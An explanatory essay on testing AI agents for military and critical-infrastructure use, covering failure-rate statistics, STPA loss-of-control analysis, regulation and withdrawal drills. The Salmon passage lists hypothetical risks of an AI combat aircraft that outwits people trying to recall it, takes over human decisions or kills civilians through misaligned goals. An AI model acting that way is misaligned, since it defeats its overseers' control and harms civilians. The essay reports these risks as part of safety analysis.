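If a system fails once in 10,000 uses on average, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.9999ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than this need enough trials to bring that probability down to 5%:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of trials the system must complete without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 trials, which would take more than four years at 20 live trials a day. If the system fails once during the trials, the number needed rises to about 47,000. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is also not especially low for a busy system. In the 2003 Iraq war, it would have meant about four misidentified aircraft in 41,000 coalition flights.

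The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use. CrowdStrike's engineers could have run their test files 30,000 times without a crash, because none of the files tested the field that later caused the failure. Simulators can run thousands of trials a day and still miss the fault that matters, as Raytheon's trainer missed Patriot's false tracks.

A random sample of missions includes too few trials of rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of missions involve a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. About 300 of 30,000 random trials will then include this condition. If the system passes them all, testers can conclude only that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 such missions. To show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need about 300,000 random trials, but only 3,000 if they tested this condition deliberately.

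A test result stops being valid if the system or its surroundings change. If the supplier updates the software every month, testers who run 20 trials a day will complete about 600 before they have to start again. If none fails, that is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 200. Earlier trials still provide some evidence if engineers can show that an update did not change the relevant part of the system. They can often show this for hand-written code, but retraining a neural network may change all of it.

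### Finding the dangers of a machine nobody has used

Deliberate testing works only if someone knows which conditions are dangerous, and a new machine has no accident record to learn from. Salmon, Baber and colleagues therefore studied a hypothetical uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.

The assessment used two methods. Work Domain Analysis maps a system's purposes, the functions that serve them and the equipment that performs those functions. In the "broken nodes" version, analysts assume that one item on the map has failed and trace the consequences. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork maps tasks, the people and machines that do them, and the information they exchange. In the "broken links" version, analysts cut one connection at a time. For example, they might cut the link that updates an aircraft's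 target list and ask what the aircraft would then attack.

Salmon and colleagues found five kinds of risk, which might look like this in practice:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the aircraft misidentifies a target in bad weather.
- **Goal alignment:** it destroys the air defences it was sent to attack, but at a cost in civilian lives that its commanders would have rejected.
- **Super-intelligence:** it outwits the people who try to recall it.
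- **Over-control:** it takes over decisions that belong to people or other units.
- **Enfeeblement:** pilots and planners lose the ability to carry out the mission without it.

Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks. The other four kinds need new controls on developers, within the AI and in the organisations around it. Conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence. Enfeeblement is more familiar, since Bainbridge described a very similar problem in 1983, but Salmon and colleagues found that it still needs better controls. Their methods depend on the analysts' imagination and can't be used to estimate how likely any of these risks is.

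Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt a method that safety engineers have used for decades. Older kinds of hazard analysis look for broken parts, and work best on systems that behave predictably and do not learn. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that an accident happens when a controller fails to keep a process within safe limits. This can happen even if every part, including the AI, works exactly as its designers intended. For an agent that controls an electricity grid, the four steps might go as follows:

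1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is a power cut. An overloaded line is a hazard because it can lead to one.
2. **Control structure.** The agent sends switching commands to substations, and sensors report the flow on each line. An operator watches the agent and can override it.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The agent might ignore an overloaded line, switch off a line that the others need, act too late or stop halfway through a plan.
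4. **Causes.** Analysts search each part of the loop for explanations. A sensor might give a false reading, or a command might never reach the substation.

The analysts can find problems of dependence in the same way if they treat the operator as a controller too. The operator might not override the agent because the operator's screen also shows the false reading. Or the operator might stop the agent in time but no longer know how to relieve the line by hand. More tests of the agent would not reveal the second problem.

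Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their approach on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. So far they have covered only a simple control loop in operation, and they leave to later work systems with several agents and AI that improves itself or changes its own training. STPA is therefore better suited to a single grid agent than to Kott's cooperating network agents or to Claude's work on its own successors. Barrett and colleagues also do not address whether anyone should deploy a more capable system at all.

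### Rules outside the Pentagon

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European armies need their own rules. It does cover AI safety components in electricity, gas, water and heating supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, which it classes as high-risk. Suppliers will have to test these systems and design them so that people can oversee them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias.

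The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Those for critical infrastructure will now apply from 2 December 2027, so a grid operator could install an agent before then without meeting them. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from August 2028. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it does not require an operator to show that staff could do the work without the AI. Separate EU cybersecurity law does require essential services to plan for continuity.

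Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts into practice a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors start, so the auditors may have little to measure the companies against at first. The audits could still help a hospital or waterworks that cannot examine a frontier model itself, but a developer's auditors cannot find out whether a hospital's night staff can work without the model.

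International rules on autonomous weapons are further off. Before a UN conference in Geneva, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist negotiating binding rules. The Science Diplomat reported that governments at the conference agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

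Armies are already using such weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years ago. The drones' maker said AI had identified the targets.

### The cost of delay

While a weapon is in testing, soldiers have to do without it. The White House memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI while competitors built their own systems with little regard for human oversight. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force likewise rejects slow bureaucracy in the face of a fast-moving threat. This is a serious objection to testing, because if a defence against drones works, people will die while officials are still testing it.

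A base might suffer ten drone attacks a month, each of which kills one person on average if it gets through. If the present defences stop five of the ten and a new agent would stop eight, each month of delay would lead to three more deaths. But the agent may also shoot down friendly aircraft. If 2,000 of these fly past each month with two people aboard each, the agent would kill an average of four people a month if it shot down 1 in 1,000, and 0.4 if it shot down 1 in 10,000.

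The agent therefore saves lives overall only if it shoots down fewer than about 1 in 1,300 friendly aircraft. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 4,000 trials without a failure, and recorded radar tracks could probably supply many of them within days. That is far fewer than 30,000 trials, but far more than a demonstration would include. The right amount of testing depends on how much harm would result from wrongly deploying the agent and from wrongly rejecting it.

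The directive is also less of an obstacle here than the objection implies. A supervised weapon that defends a base against drones can skip the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in other urgent cases.

An army that fields a weapon too hastily can also lose the use of it, as happened when the Air Force restricted Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. Rivals who skip testing run the same risk. A country under invasion may reasonably accept more mistakes than one that chooses when to attack.

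### How to test dependence

An organisation can begin assessing its dependence on an agent while staff still do the work without it. It should record how long each task takes them, how many mistakes they make and how many people they need. These figures will be hard to reconstruct after a few years of automation. The organisation should also decide how long each task can stop before someone comes to harm, which might be two minutes for emergency calls and several hours for staff rosters. Neither of the two recommendations in Eshelman and Derrick's 2015 article included measurements or time limits like these.

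The central test is a withdrawal drill, in which managers switch the agent off and staff carry on without it. Early drills should be short, announced in advance and held at a quiet time, with the agent ready to be switched back on. An army can hold them during exercises. Later drills should be held at night, without warning, with whoever is on shift, because a hand-picked team of veterans would hide any loss of skill. The Pentagon's removal of Claude amounted to an easy, unplanned drill.

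Switching the agent off tests only whether people can do its work. To find out whether staff can notice a fault and stop the agent, testers can show them plausible but wrong output in a copy of the system that controls nothing real. The table gives invented results for a task that can safely stop for 30 minutes.

| Minutes needed to | Agent switched off | Agent gives wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 1 | 45 |
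| Decide to stop using the agent | 4 | 10 |
| Start the fallback | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **25** | **75** |

The organisation passes the easier drill with five minutes to spare and fails the harder one badly. Staff take 45 minutes to notice that something is wrong, so a faster fallback would not fix this. They need an independent source of information, such as a separate meter or a regular manual check.

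A fallback that starts on time may still be too slow to keep up. If a dispatch centre receives 50 calls an hour and can handle only 40 with paper records, it will be 60 calls behind after six hours. Drills should therefore sometimes last a whole shift or longer. Drills are better at exposing large weaknesses than at proving that a fallback is reliable. Ten successful drills show, with 95% confidence, only that the fallback fails less than about 26% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, or almost five years of monthly practice.

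The assessors should also list everything that the agent and its fallback each need, including suppliers, models, operating systems, data, networks, electricity and staff. Anything that both need can disable both at once. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a shared component causes a tenth of the agent's failures and takes the fallback down too, the figure rises to about nine hours. Assessors can find many shared components on paper, then disconnect some of them during a drill to check whether the lists were complete.

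A hospital cannot tell from its own list of components and suppliers whether the neighbouring hospital that would take its patients in an emergency relies on the same supplier. A regulator would have to collect and compare the lists, and guard them closely because they would show an attacker which component to target.

If the fallback is too slow, the organisation can keep the older system running, train more people or give the agent less to do. It will also need to repeat the drills when the agent, the workload or the staff change. A control room that passes with twenty experienced operators may fail three years later with ten new ones, even if the agent is the same.
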